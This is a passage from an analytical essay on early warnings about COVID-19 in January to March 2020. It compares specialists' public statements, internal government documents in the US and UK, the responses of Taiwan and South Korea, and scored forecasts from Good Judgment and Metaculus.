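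Some specialists may have kept quiet about their worries for fear of crying wolf. Mark Wilson, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, said that people stop paying attention to anyone who raises the alarm too often. Céline Gounder, an adviser to the incoming president, said that experts had hesitated to call this the big pandemic "for fear of seeming alarmist". Unlike the history of outbreaks that fizzled, this fear was no reason to think a pandemic less likely. If Gounder is right, some specialists were more worried than they let on, and the public record makes the profession look more complacent than it was. It is hard to know how often this happened, because by the end of 2020 it was more comfortable for specialists to say they had been careful than to admit they had been wrong.

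Several people relied too heavily on the precedent of SARS and MERS. Wilson defended the doubts about early reports of presymptomatic spread, arguing that accepting an uncorroborated finding can be as bad as missing a real one. Others trusted American institutions. Ashish Jha, then a professor of global health at Harvard, later told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that in January he had worried about the world's response but not America's, because America had the CDC.

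Fauci was more forgiving of his colleagues. He said that in January it had been "a reasonable assumption" that the virus would behave like SARS or MERS. That is fair for most of January, though Fauci himself had dropped the assumption by 2 February. He also asked what ordinary people would have done if officials had tried to close the country over three or four cases, but hardly anyone was demanding that. Those giving warnings in early February mostly asked hospitals and governments to prepare, which would have cost far less than closing anything.

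Some specialists spoke up early, with little effect. On 7 January, Daniel Lucey of Georgetown University called the Wuhan pneumonia "Disease X", WHO's label for an unknown pathogen that could cause a devastating epidemic, in a post on an infectious disease society's website. He later emailed a warning to journalists and to a dozen doctors and health officials, but "just got silence".

### Michael Osterholm, right and wrong

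The statements of Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, show why it is difficult to sort specialists into those who understood the virus and those who didn't. CIDRAP keeps a list of his quotations from January, and a reader's comment on The Insight, the newsletter of the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, gives dates for some of them.

Osterholm was fairly calm at first. Earlier in January he had said that he would not call a coronavirus a pandemic agent, and he praised the Chinese authorities' containment efforts. On 21 January he warned of superspreading, in which a few highly infectious people cause a large share of the cases. On 24 January he said that the virus could pass from person to person through "just breathing" and might spread quickly around the world. Both warnings were correct and early. Also that month, he said that Americans should be very concerned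 about supplies of medicines and equipment from China, but not about falling ill themselves.

When China's health minister reported presymptomatic spread on 26 January, Osterholm told CNN that he "seriously" doubted Chinese officials had data to support the claim, and that he knew of no such case in 17 years of work on coronaviruses. Five days later, in MinnPost's *Is it time to worry about coronavirus yet?* (2020), he said he had "no doubt" the virus would cross the world and reach the United States. He said that stopping it would be like "controlling the wind", and that every health care organisation in the country should be getting out its plans for mass infections. By 24 February he was writing that people could transmit the virus before they had symptoms, or without ever developing any.

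Osterholm told MinnPost (2021) a year later that he had begun with "a built-in bias" that anything other than influenza was good news, and that evidence of early transmission was the key thing that changed his mind. The dated record fits this only loosely, because he rejected that evidence just days before he predicted worldwide spread. He may have accepted it in between, since the German report of spread without symptoms appeared on 30 January. But the reason he gave on 31 January was that the virus was spreading about as fast as flu, which could be observed without knowing how it spread so quickly.

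His colleagues combined the two questions differently. The table draws on CNN's 26 January article *China says coronavirus can spread before symptoms show* and on what the same people said over the following week.

| | On spread before symptoms | On where the outbreak was heading |
|---|---|---|
| Osterholm | Doubted it | "No doubt" it would cross the world |
| Offit | Would not be surprised | The US would contain it "real quick" |
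| Schaffner | "A game changer" | Wide spread unlikely where health systems were alert |
| Fauci | Wanted to see the data, then had "no doubt" | Almost certainly a pandemic, severity unknown |

Offit and Schaffner were readier than Osterholm to accept the most alarming fact about the virus, that people without symptoms could spread it, but they were much less alarmed. Fauci was certain of it because of the German report, which he said in KVIA's *‘There’s no doubt’* "lays the question to rest", a few days before its flaw came to light. Yet on 2 February he told McNeil that people without symptoms "are not normally major drivers of epidemics". Among these four people, being right about symptomless spread did not guarantee being right about the pandemic, or the reverse, though four are too few to support a general conclusion.

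### Eric Feigl-Ding and the preprint

Eric Feigl-Ding, an epidemiologist then affiliated with Harvard who had mostly researched diet and chronic disease, wrote the most widely shared warning of January. After seeing the first version of Read and colleagues' preprint, with its R0 of 3.8, he called the figure "thermonuclear pandemic level bad" in a Twitter thread.

Other epidemiologists objected to the thread. One of them, Michael Bazaco, called it "fearmongering hyperbole, and borderline public health malpractice". In *China Coronavirus*, an Atlantic article from 30 January, Madrigal (2020) used the thread as an example of how misinformation spreads. Feigl-Ding had not known that the researchers had already lowered their estimate of R0 to 2.5. Madrigal also objected that R0 does not measure severity.

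The critics were right that he had taken one unreviewed number from the preprint, missed a correction and treated contagiousness as if it were severity. But the correction, from 3.8 to 2.5, made little difference to whether a pandemic was possible. With an R0 of 3.8, a country must prevent about 74% of transmission to stop an epidemic, and with 2.5 it must still prevent 60%. By the time Madrigal's article came out, Read and colleagues had raised their estimate again, to 3.11.

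Feigl-Ding was therefore right to raise the alarm, but the argument in his thread was poor. His critics corrected it, and people who read only the corrections could easily have concluded that there was little to worry about.

### Comparing experts with outsiders

By spring 2020, many commentators had concluded that clever amateurs had done better than the experts. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, wrote that until mid-March people would have been better off trusting "the alarmists of anonymous Twitter" than official pronouncements. In April, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, tested the idea on his blog, Windows on Theory, by looking back at people's tweets from the time.

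Barak had meant to compare several people on each side, but "due to laziness" he chose one institute at Imperial College London to represent the experts and the economist Robin Hanson to represent the contrarians. He also included Douthat, to see whether the columnist had followed his own advice. The comparison covered 1 January to 14 February.

- 1–19 January: Imperial tweeted several times about the outbreak. Barak found nothing on it from Hanson or Douthat.
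- 20–31 January: Imperial published its R0 estimate of 2.6. Hanson commented approvingly on China's response. Douthat wrote that America's problems in the 2020s were problems of decadence.
- 1–14 February: Imperial gave early estimates of the fatality rate. Hanson recognized that the virus would spread widely, and on 14 February proposed deliberately infecting paid volunteers in a controlled way. Douthat still had not mentioned the virus.

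Barak left the conclusions to his readers, but he remarked that all the information Hanson had offered until 13 February was also available from the experts. On this evidence, the outsiders were not ahead of the experts, who had published the important numbers first. Hanson's one really contrarian contribution was a policy proposal.

The sample is too small and too favourable to the experts to show much beyond that. The Imperial group was among the best-informed and most worried in the world. If Barak had picked Schaffner or JAMA to represent the experts, Hanson would have come out well ahead. Barak also hand-picked the outsiders, and Douthat was a poor choice to represent people who warned early, because he hadn't done so. When a reader objected that the risk theorist Nassim Taleb had been warning people since early January, Barak could find only a paper from 26 January, which he called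 "almost detail free". But a warning with no new information can still be useful if it persuades people to act on what the experts have already published.

The period Barak examined also ended a month before Douthat's, and he looked at a research group's tweets, while Douthat was complaining about official pronouncements. Both could be right, because someone who followed the Imperial team in January would have been as well informed as anyone on Twitter, but someone who listened only to health agencies might not have been.

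## What governments knew and wrote internally

Officials' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe, because officials speaking in public have to think about panic, financial markets and their own credibility. Journalists, campaign groups and public inquiries have since obtained many of the emails, memos and cables that officials wrote in early 2020. Officials often expressed more alarm in these documents than in public. The documents also help to distinguish three failures that people often treat as one: officials may not see a threat, some may see it but fail to convince the people in charge, or the people in charge may accept the warning but have no workable plan for acting on it.

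### The Red Dawn emails

The most famous files come from an email group of American doctors and officials, hosted by Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer of the Department of Homeland Security. The group took its name from *Red Dawn*, a 1984 film in which teenagers fight off a foreign invasion. The author Michael Lewis explained in CBS News' *Doctors, scientists who warned officials about oncoming pandemic* that the group's core was seven doctors who had all worked in the White House but no longer had any part in federal decisions.

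Carter Mecher, a physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote some of the bluntest messages. Inference's *Expertise Unheeded* recounts how, years earlier, he had compared American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic. St Louis had half Philadelphia's death rate because it took similar measures sooner. So he was already thinking about timing when the Wuhan figures came in. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (Kime, 2020) quotes his complaint on 28 January that WHO and the CDC "were behind the curve" and his warning that "any way you cut it, this is going to be bad". He thought the virus was about as transmissible as flu, with a fatality rate like that of the worst flu season.

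The same day, James Lawler, a Navy veteran who had served in the Bush and Obama administrations, sent the group a list of "Great Understatements in History". It included "just a bad flu season" for Wuhan and "summer heat wave" for Hiroshima. By 9 February, members were calling for social distancing. These messages were early correct warnings, though members sent them to colleagues rather than the public.

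### What the cruise ship revealed

The group's best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, the ship that Japan quarantined at Yokohama. The epidemic modellers had left open how severe the disease was, and the ship offered a way to estimate this because the number of people aboard was fixed and health workers tested many who felt well. ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save America* reports that an 80-year-old passenger who left the ship on 25 January later tested positive, that officials found ten more infections soon after the ship reached Yokohama on 3 February, and that the total was 691 a little over two weeks later.

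On 25 February Mecher sent the group a chart in which as many as 1.7 million Americans died. He had based it on the ship's rates of infection and illness, as American Oversight's *‘We Are Flying Blind’* (2020) describes. One can do a rough version of the sum with the final figures, which appear in *Public Health Responses to COVID-19 Outbreaks on Cruise Ships* (2020):

1. Of 3,711 people aboard, 712 tested positive, or 19%. The same share of 330 million Americans is about 63 million.
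2. Nine of the 712 died, or 1.3%. The same share of 63 million is about 800,000.

This is about half of Mecher's upper figure, and either step could be badly off. The quarantine probably limited the spread on board, which makes 19% too low for a country that does nothing. Cruise passengers are old, so 1.3% is too high for a whole population. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) adjusted for age and estimated that 0.6% of infected people in China died, with a range of 0.2% to 1.3%. Even 0.2% of 63 million is about 127,000 deaths, twice the toll of a bad flu year. Data from the ship couldn't predict the American death toll, but they made it very hard to defend the claim that the virus was no worse than flu.

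The outbreak was also relevant to whether border controls could work, because 331 of the 712 people infected had no symptoms when tested. Dan Hanfling, a disaster response expert in the group, called this "the big red flag that the government missed".

Some of the group's other reasoning was weaker. Eva Lee, who directed a centre for health care modelling at Georgia Tech, calculated from cases in Hubei that the virus was 10 to 30 times deadlier than seasonal flu. She called this a lower bound because China had shut the province down. A shutdown reduces the number of deaths, but it doesn't lower the apparent death rate per case, and the uncounted mild cases in Hubei raised that rate. On 28 February, Mecher forecast that 461,000 veterans would fall ill and 30,736 would die, or about one death for every 15 people ill. On the ship, about one in 42 people with symptoms died.

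Lawler's estimates were closer to the outcome. In February he told a gathering of hospital executives to expect 96 million infections and as many as 480,000 deaths without a clear and aggressive response. The United States recorded about that many deaths within a year. The match is partly luck, because he assumed a much weaker response than the country eventually made.

### Who read the warnings

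The warnings did reach the government, since the email chain at various times included 25 federal officials involved in the response. When Lee wrote that a young woman without symptoms had infected five relatives, Robert Kadlec, the assistant health secretary for preparedness, replied, "Eva is this true?!" He added that if so, there was a huge hole in the screening and quarantine effort. Fauci later told ABC News that he "didn't pay that much attention" to the emails.

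Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, had other evidence, which was reassuring. The first known American patient had 50 to 60 contacts before isolation, and none of them caught the virus. The CDC then traced about 850 contacts of 12 more patients and found two infections, both in spouses. The thirteen patients had therefore apparently infected only two people, far too few to sustain an epidemic. Redfield acknowledged that he may have been "lulled".

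Redfield gave his data too much weight. If a few people cause most infections, a sample of thirteen can easily include none of those people. These were also patients the CDC had already found and isolated, and the danger came from infected people it had missed. Still, the leadership did consider evidence. Redfield was relying on results from the United States, while Mecher and Lee were arguing from a ship and a Chinese province.

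At a panel in Washington in mid-February, Fauci said publicly that the risk was "really relatively low", with 13 confirmed American cases, but also that there was "absolutely" a risk of a global pandemic. Branswell, the moderator, objected that there was "no force field around China". Fauci called the question of what to tell the public "very fine-line sensitive", which suggests he chose his words partly for their effect.

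Matthew Hepburn, an Army infectious disease expert on the chain, addressed the worry about credibility by proposing to treat the outbreak as the next pandemic "for now", since "we can always scale back if the outbreak dissipates". Accepting his proposal only required thinking that a pandemic was plausible and that the first steps were easy to reverse.

### Navarro's memos and Messonnier's briefing

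Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, wrote the most prominent warnings from inside the White House. Axios' *Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January* (2020) reported that he addressed one memo to the National Security Council on 29 January and another to the president on 23 February. In the first, he wrote that a pandemic could kill up to 543,000 Americans and cost up to $5.7 trillion, according to The Week's *Trump trade adviser Peter Navarro started warning about a deadly pandemic*. In the second, he raised the possible death toll to between one and two million.

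In the January memo, Navarro argued from the size of the possible loss, without predicting that it would happen. He also considered a mild outcome, which the NZ Herald likened to seasonal flu. In a passage quoted in The New American's *Trump Trade Advisor's Memos*, he wrote that once the probability of a pandemic passed "roughly 1%", "the dominant strategy is aggressive containment", beginning with an immediate ban on travel from China. A 1% chance of losing $5.7 trillion is an expected loss of $57 billion, so a ban that cost less would be worth imposing if it reliably prevented the pandemic.

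The ban on travel from China that Navarro recommended couldn't keep the virus out alone. Trump restricted travel from China on 31 January, but Redfield estimated that 60,000 people a day then came back from Europe for two or three weeks after Europe had become a threat. He thought these arrivals, around a million in total, brought in most of the infections that seeded the US outbreak. Navarro had also long favoured a harder line on China, so he might well have recommended the ban on weaker evidence. In his memo he argued well for acting even when the odds of a pandemic were low, but the remedy he proposed was too narrow.

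The CDC's public position changed in late February. Nancy Messonnier, who ran its centre for respiratory diseases, had already said that "the day may come" when American communities would need to close schools and businesses. On 25 February she told reporters that wider spread in the United States was "not so much a question of if, but when" (Santhanam, 2020, *Virus spread in U.S. is not a question of 'if but when'*). She attributed the change to the previous week's data and the spread in other countries (MDedge, 2020). This was roughly the same evidence that changed everyone else's minds that week, but she stated the conclusion much more plainly.

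Her superiors did not reinforce the message. At a press conference that afternoon, a health official promised that the administration would be "aggressively transparent" (transcript at Rev, 2020). Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, said in late February that the country had "contained" the virus, and he was still defending that claim in May (*Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread*). On the day of Messonnier's briefing, Trump told business leaders in New Delhi that the United States was "in very good shape". The next day he said that cases would soon be "close to zero".

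Even officials who believed her lacked the means to act. The CDC's first test kits, sent out in early February, gave unreliable results. Mecher wrote on 20 February that slow laboratory confirmation meant "we are going to have to fly blind early on". According to KFF Health News' *'Red Dawn Breaking Bad'*, he advised planning as if protective equipment would run out, the same week the health secretary told Congress the country had 30 million high-grade masks and needed 300 million. OPB's *Medical supply chain shortages led to deadly consequences* (2020) reported that officials had been worrying about medical supplies in memos since January, but the White House did not use its emergency production powers until late March.

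The American files therefore support all three diagnoses, for different people. Redfield did not fully see the threat. Mecher, Lawler and Lee saw it but persuaded too few of the people above them. The shortage of working tests and masks would have hampered even a president who fully agreed with them.

These files are a skewed sample, because reporters look for the messages that came true and officials have a motive to release them. Navarro's memos surfaced in April, when the White House was being criticized for its slow response. A State Department summary obtained by U.S. Right to Know (2023) lists a single coronavirus researcher as taking part in hundreds of Red Dawn emails from around 22 January, but most readers have seen only a few dozen lines. Nobody has sought out and released the messages of officials who privately wrote that the virus would pass. Emails between the CDC and state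 health departments, which NM Political Report describes, are less flattering and show that the CDC underestimated the virus. When it alerted Nevada to about 80 possible patients to monitor, four of them did not live there.

### Britain's lost month

The British record is a better sample because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry, has published more than 7,000 documents from the time, many of them embarrassing to the people who wrote them. They show that officials noticed the outbreak quickly. On 3 January Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded a ProMED bulletin to the chair of the government's committee on new viruses and asked him to report any "whispers from your Chinese academic contacts". The email appears in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Late in January the deputy ambassador in Beijing cabled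 London that China would do everything it could to control the outbreak, but that the challenge was "substantial".

In the UK, a group of epidemic modellers reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the government. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who joined the modellers in January, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he never attended a SAGE meeting. On 2 March the modellers wrote that an unchecked epidemic like China's could infect as many as 80% of Britons and kill about 1% of those infected. They did not calculate the number of deaths this implied, but Grey and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, put it at more than 500,000. On 3 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that the country was "extremely well prepared".

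As a share of the population, this was a worse scenario than any of the American ones.

| Date (2020) | Source | Deaths in the bad scenario | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Navarro | up to 543,000 in the US | 0.16% |
| February | Lawler | up to 480,000 in the US | 0.15% |
| 23 February | Navarro | 1 to 2 million in the US | 0.3–0.6% |
| 25 February | Mecher | up to 1.7 million in the US | 0.5% |
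| 2 March | British modellers | over 500,000 in the UK | 0.8% |

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on the government's decisions in November 2025. Her *Module 2 report* calls the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". All four UK governments knew of a worst-case scenario in which 80% of people would catch the virus. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, and neither COBR nor the cabinet met during the February school holiday. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the report attributes Johnson's lack of urgency partly to "his optimism that it would amount to nothing".

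Ministers could know the worst case and still be optimistic because a worst-case scenario describes how bad things could get, not how likely that is. A minister could accept the 80% figure as a planning assumption and privately put the chance of it at one in fifty. That would have been harder if the advisers had given even a rough probability.

The other part of the explanation is that ministers thought they had a plan. They meant to contain the first outbreaks by tracing contacts and then slow the spread, but tracing enough contacts required a testing system that didn't exist. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames misleading assurances from the health department, a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, and a shortage of tests that hid how far the virus had spread. On 13 March, an official from Johnson's office wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a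 notepad during a meeting of scientific advisers.

Britain is thus the clearest case of a government that received the warning, accepted it on paper and had no adequate plan. It also partly failed to see the threat, which the inquiry emphasizes more. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, told the inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of the concern, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. He was recalling this more than three years later, but his account fits what his group wrote on 2 March.

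Hallett dates the first clear warning signs to when the advisers learned that China had far more cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. The Imperial team had published evidence of both by 17 January. Calling February a "lost month" is therefore not just hindsight, even though one of the warning signs listed in The Doctor's account, the spread to Italy, came to light only on 21 February. The inquiry's view is that the government should have spent February getting ready and begun the lockdown one week earlier than 23 March.

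### Taiwan's email to WHO

Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO, emailed the organisation about Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Taiwanese and American officials later accused WHO of ignoring a warning of human-to-human transmission. In April 2020 Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, released the text, which The Hindu printed. The email cites that day's news, in which "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases were reported in Wuhan, China". It adds that the local authorities had told the media that the cases "were believed not to be SARS", but that the samples were "still under examination" and "cases have been isolated for treatment". Taiwan then asked WHO for any relevant information.

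The email does not mention transmission between people. Chen argued that the warning was implicit, because any medical professional would know what circumstances require isolation, and because China commonly uses "atypical pneumonia" to refer to SARS. According to the Taipei Times (2020), he also told reporters that Taiwan could not state definitively that people were infecting each other when it had no confirmed cases of its own. This was a good reason not to make the claim, but in giving it Chen conceded that Taiwan had not made it.

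Isolating patients with an unexplained pneumonia is a normal precaution, so a reader at WHO could have taken the email's mention of isolation as a sign of spread between people or as routine. ProMED had already published a fuller account. According to the timeline of Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019), China told Taiwan that evening that there was no obvious spread between people. The email shows that Taiwanese officials were on their guard, but it contains no forecast and does not qualify as an early correct warning.

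Taiwan's actions at its own border are better evidence of concern. On the same day, health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. Such checks miss infected people who still feel well, so they cannot explain much of Taiwan's later success. But they cost little, and Taiwan began them three weeks before China confirmed person-to-person spread.

### South Korea's push for tests

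On 17 December 2019, two dozen specialists in South Korea worked through a scenario very close to the real event, in which a Korean family catches pneumonia on a trip to China, where an unidentified disease has appeared. PreventionWeb's *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* describes the drill, which Reuters learned of from an undisclosed government document. The specialists concluded that the country needed a test for coronaviruses in general, since a test for one known virus might miss a new, related one.

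That preparation let the Korean disease control agency (KCDC) have a testing method by 4 January and begin testing suspected cases on 9 January, before anyone had published the new virus's genome. The method was slow because laboratories first looked for any coronavirus and then sequenced what they found. At the end of January, the KCDC (2020) announced a one-step replacement that cut the time from 24 hours to six, and promised it to private clinics within days.

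On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting in Seoul's main railway station, asked them to develop test kits quickly, and promised emergency approval in return. Korea Biomedical Review (2020) reported the meeting at the time, so its date does not depend on anyone's memory. The regulator approved the first kit on 4 February, around the time American laboratories were discovering that the CDC's kit did not work. By early March, South Korea could run as many as 20,000 tests a day. The country still had a large outbreak in February, but testing allowed officials to detect it.

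Lee Sang-won, a KCDC expert who attended the meeting, told Reuters in March that "we believed that it could develop into a pandemic" (The Japan Times, 2020). In another version of the interview, he conceded that "we might be a bit overreacting at that time" (RNZ, 2020). He was speaking after the policy had succeeded, which makes his account of what officials believed somewhat less reliable. The meeting was a call to prepare, so it meets the definition of an early correct warning regardless of what he privately thought.

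### How much SARS and MERS explain

Officials in both places attribute their vigilance to an earlier epidemic. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare cites SARS in 2003. Lee cited the MERS outbreak of 2015, in which a single returning traveller set off infections across South Korean hospitals, and said the agency's motto had been "never again".

This is probably right but incomplete, because many American specialists also had SARS and MERS in mind and concluded that coronaviruses could be contained. For most Americans, the earlier outbreaks were threats that had passed with little harm at home, while in South Korea MERS had exposed a shortage of tests and slow approval of new ones. South Korea then changed its rules so that regulators could clear test kits in an emergency, and kept practising. Without these preparations, the memory of MERS might still have made officials nervous in January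 2020, but they could not have built a testing system in a month.

Two successes are too few to settle the matter, and Taiwan and South Korea also had close travel links with China, which gave their officials more reason to worry regardless of their history. But neither government needed to be confident of a pandemic to act. Lee thought his agency might have been overreacting. Hepburn urged colleagues in Washington to overreact, but they had no working test to distribute.

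## Forecasts that were recorded and scored

Most of the internal messages from early 2020 became public because somebody had a reason to release them, and few contain a probability. By contrast, forecasting platforms, which are websites that record, combine and score many people's predictions, keep the bad forecasts as well as the good ones. Their users attach a number and a date to each forecast before anyone knows the answer. Two platforms, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, had questions about the Wuhan outbreak in January 2020. In mid-February, a group at the University of Massachusetts began collecting similar forecasts from epidemic modellers.

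### How platforms record and score forecasts

A platform first needs a question whose answer people won't be able to dispute later, and such questions can be tricky to write. On 28 January Good Judgment Open posted a question about WHO's case count on 20 March. On 17 February it had to add a note specifying which cases counted, because WHO had begun to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test.

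Participants divide 100% among the possible answers and can revise their forecasts as often as they like. They made about four forecasts each on this question. On Metaculus, people forecasting a quantity draw a probability curve over a range of values. The site combines the curves and gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate, according to the Time article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020).

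Good Judgment also runs a smaller, paid panel of superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found the first of them. They recruited thousands of volunteers for a contest run by a US intelligence research agency, and each year they put the best 2% into teams. They also averaged the volunteers' probabilities and "extremized" the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The rationale is that each person has only part of the relevant information, so the average is more cautious than the forecast of someone who had all of it.

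The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast for each possible answer and what happened (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Some researchers prefer the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the right answer. It is −0.22 for 80%, −3.5 for 3% and minus infinity for 0%.

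With either score, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the Brier score barely penalizes ignoring a small risk. If forecasters think a disaster has a 10% chance, their expected penalty is 0.18 if they report 10% and 0.20 if they round down to zero. With the log score, rounding down to zero brings an infinite penalty if the disaster happens. Neither score depends on the stakes, so missing a pandemic hurts a forecaster's score no more than missing an election result.

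Numerical forecasts are also harder to reinterpret afterwards than verbal ones. The science writer Tom Chivers (2020) headlined his first article on the virus, in January, "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", and later admitted that almost nothing could have proved him wrong. In April he gave a 65% chance that the UK would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed deaths by April 2021. The toll passed 75,000 before the end of 2020, so the outcome he thought more likely did not happen, although one miss at 65% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

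These records still need careful reading. Good Judgment Open now shows a final crowd forecast of 100% for the correct answer to its January question, but that is because WHO's count had passed the threshold before the question closed. Dated values from February are harder to find. A reader commented under Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* that they had saved a copy of Good Judgment's later COVID dashboard every day, but that the copies did not contain the estimates.

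Many prominent people are also missing from the platforms. Tetlock told the New Statesman that "the more famous the pundit", the more reluctant they were to enter a transparent tournament. The platforms' records can therefore show how well practised forecasters did, but not how they compared with most of the specialists who appeared in the news.

### The superforecasters' 3%

On 20 February, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% probability that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. Two weeks later they saw no reason to revise it, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog*. WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

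Law presented Good Judgment's forecasts on this question as a success. She wrote that in early February the team had predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and that the world had reached 200,000 on 19 March. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, presented the 3% as a failure and concluded that the best predictive institutions had missed the pandemic, and that predicting its scale in mid-February was "really hard".

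Alexander is right that the team's favoured range of 100,000 to 200,000 was wrong, because the total was above 200,000. Law has a point that the range was not far off in size, given that WHO had counted only 45,171 cases by 12 February. However, someone in early February could have reached that range by expecting the epidemic to keep growing inside China and hardly anywhere else.

The 3% was also not the probability of a pandemic, because a pandemic could have grown too slowly to pass 200,000 cases in time. WHO's count for China had nearly flattened by 20 February and ended up at about 81,000, so the count outside China had to rise from 1,073 to about 119,000 in 29 days. That is a 111-fold increase, or 6.8 doublings, one every 4.3 days. The table gives the result for other growth rates.

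| Doubling time outside China | Cases outside China on 20 March | World total | Range on Good Judgment's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8,000 | 89,000 | 25,000–100,000 |
| 6 days | 31,000 | 112,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| 5 days | 60,000 | 141,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| 4 days | 163,000 | 244,000 | over 200,000 |
| 3 days | 872,000 | 953,000 | over 200,000 |

If cases had doubled every five days, there would have been 60,000 outside China, and the superforecasters' favoured range would have been correct. That would clearly have been a pandemic. WHO first used the word on 11 March, when the worldwide total was 118,000. A superforecaster could therefore have thought a pandemic likely on 20 February and still have given low odds to 200,000 cases by the deadline. Alexander infers too much from those odds.

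Low odds were also fairly reasonable given the data available that day. The count outside China had risen from 441 to 1,073 since 12 February, doubling about every six days, and extending that trend gave about 110,000 cases worldwide. More than half of the 1,073 had been aboard the *Diamond Princess*, where cases could not keep doubling for long. Without the ship, the remaining 452 cases had to double every 3.6 days for the event to occur. Perhaps 10% would have been a wiser forecast than 3%, but the outcome alone does not show that 3% was too low.

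The superforecasters' failure to revise their forecast is harder to defend. By 23 February WHO had recorded 1,769 cases outside China, and the count was now doubling every 4.2 days, almost exactly the speed required. That rate was based on only three days of data, and some of the rise came from health authorities finding infections that had been there for weeks. But the superforecasters became more confident over the next fortnight. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from a political risk consultancy, reports that their probability for 100,000 to 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. On 13 March it was still 86%, with 13% on more than 200,000.

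The bulletin of 13 March suggests that the error came from assuming nearly linear growth. It noted that WHO's case total, 125,288, had risen by about 7,000 in a day, and that "at this rate" it would reach about 190,000 by 20 March. But China's total was almost flat at about 81,000, so nearly all the new cases were elsewhere, where the count had grown by 19% in a day from about 37,000. At that pace, the count outside China would double every four days and the world total would be about 258,000 on 20 March. The bulletin did add that further spread and more testing could easily push the total past 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of only 13%.

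The superforecasters' 13 March forecast scores worse than an uninformed guess if near misses earn no credit, but better if they do. Its Brier score is about 1.5, while giving each of the five ranges 20% would have scored 0.8 (lower is better). A variant for ordered answers, which scores each boundary between ranges separately and takes the average, gives the forecast about 0.4 and the uninformed guess 0.6. Much of the disagreement between Law and Alexander is over whether near misses should earn credit.

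Other forecasts from the same organisation suggest a broader underestimate. On 6 March, according to Eurasia Group, the superforecasters still saw a 51% chance that the euro area's economy would not shrink in any quarter up to the end of 2020. It shrank sharply in the first half of the year. *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), a Good Judgment Open question from 21 February about deaths by 1 June, offered "More than 5,500" as its highest answer, so people who expected 6,000 deaths had to choose the same answer as people who expected 600,000. At the time, WHO had reported 2,009 deaths. Its count passed 5,500 on 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

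These misses all follow from underestimating the spread outside China, so they amount to roughly one big mistake.

Individual superforecasters may have been more worried than the panel. If Good Judgment was still extremizing its averages in 2020, the average member gave more than 3%. Shannon Gifford, a superforecaster who worked for the mayor of Denver, told Law that she had brought up the virus in large meetings as early as January and got blank looks. Her account is a recollection from June, so it does not qualify as an early correct warning. Tetlock credited the experts with the early warning, telling Law that they had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger", and claimed an advantage for talented amateurs only in the later phase of the crisis.

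### What Metaculus users expected

Metaculus was busier than Good Judgment in the first weeks. Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey, in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, counted more than 18,000 predictions about the pandemic there since late January. (Two of them founded the site and the third advised it.)

On 19 January the site opened *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), which asked about infections before 2021 on a scale that stopped at 100,000. When the question closed on 10 February, its 74 forecasters gave a 78.9% chance that the total would be higher. Wu and colleagues had already estimated about 76,000 infections in Wuhan alone by 25 January, so this forecast was less bold than it looks. The cap is better evidence of expectations at the time the question opened, because whoever wrote it presumably thought 100,000 was high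 enough to cover most of what might happen.

Eight days later, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020) had a scale that ran to one billion. The median of 331 million infections now shown on the page is the closing value from late March, when much of the world was under lockdown and such a forecast was less remarkable than it would have been in January.

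To find out what the crowd thought earlier, one has to look for people who quoted it at the time. Several did in the comments under *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, a post from about 27 January on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The commenters did not always give dates, so these are approximate:

- Late January: a 7% chance of more than a billion infections in 2020.
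- Late January: a 2% chance of more than 100 million deaths, later 3%.
- 30 January: a median of about 3,500 deaths.
- 4 February: a median of slightly over 10,000 deaths.

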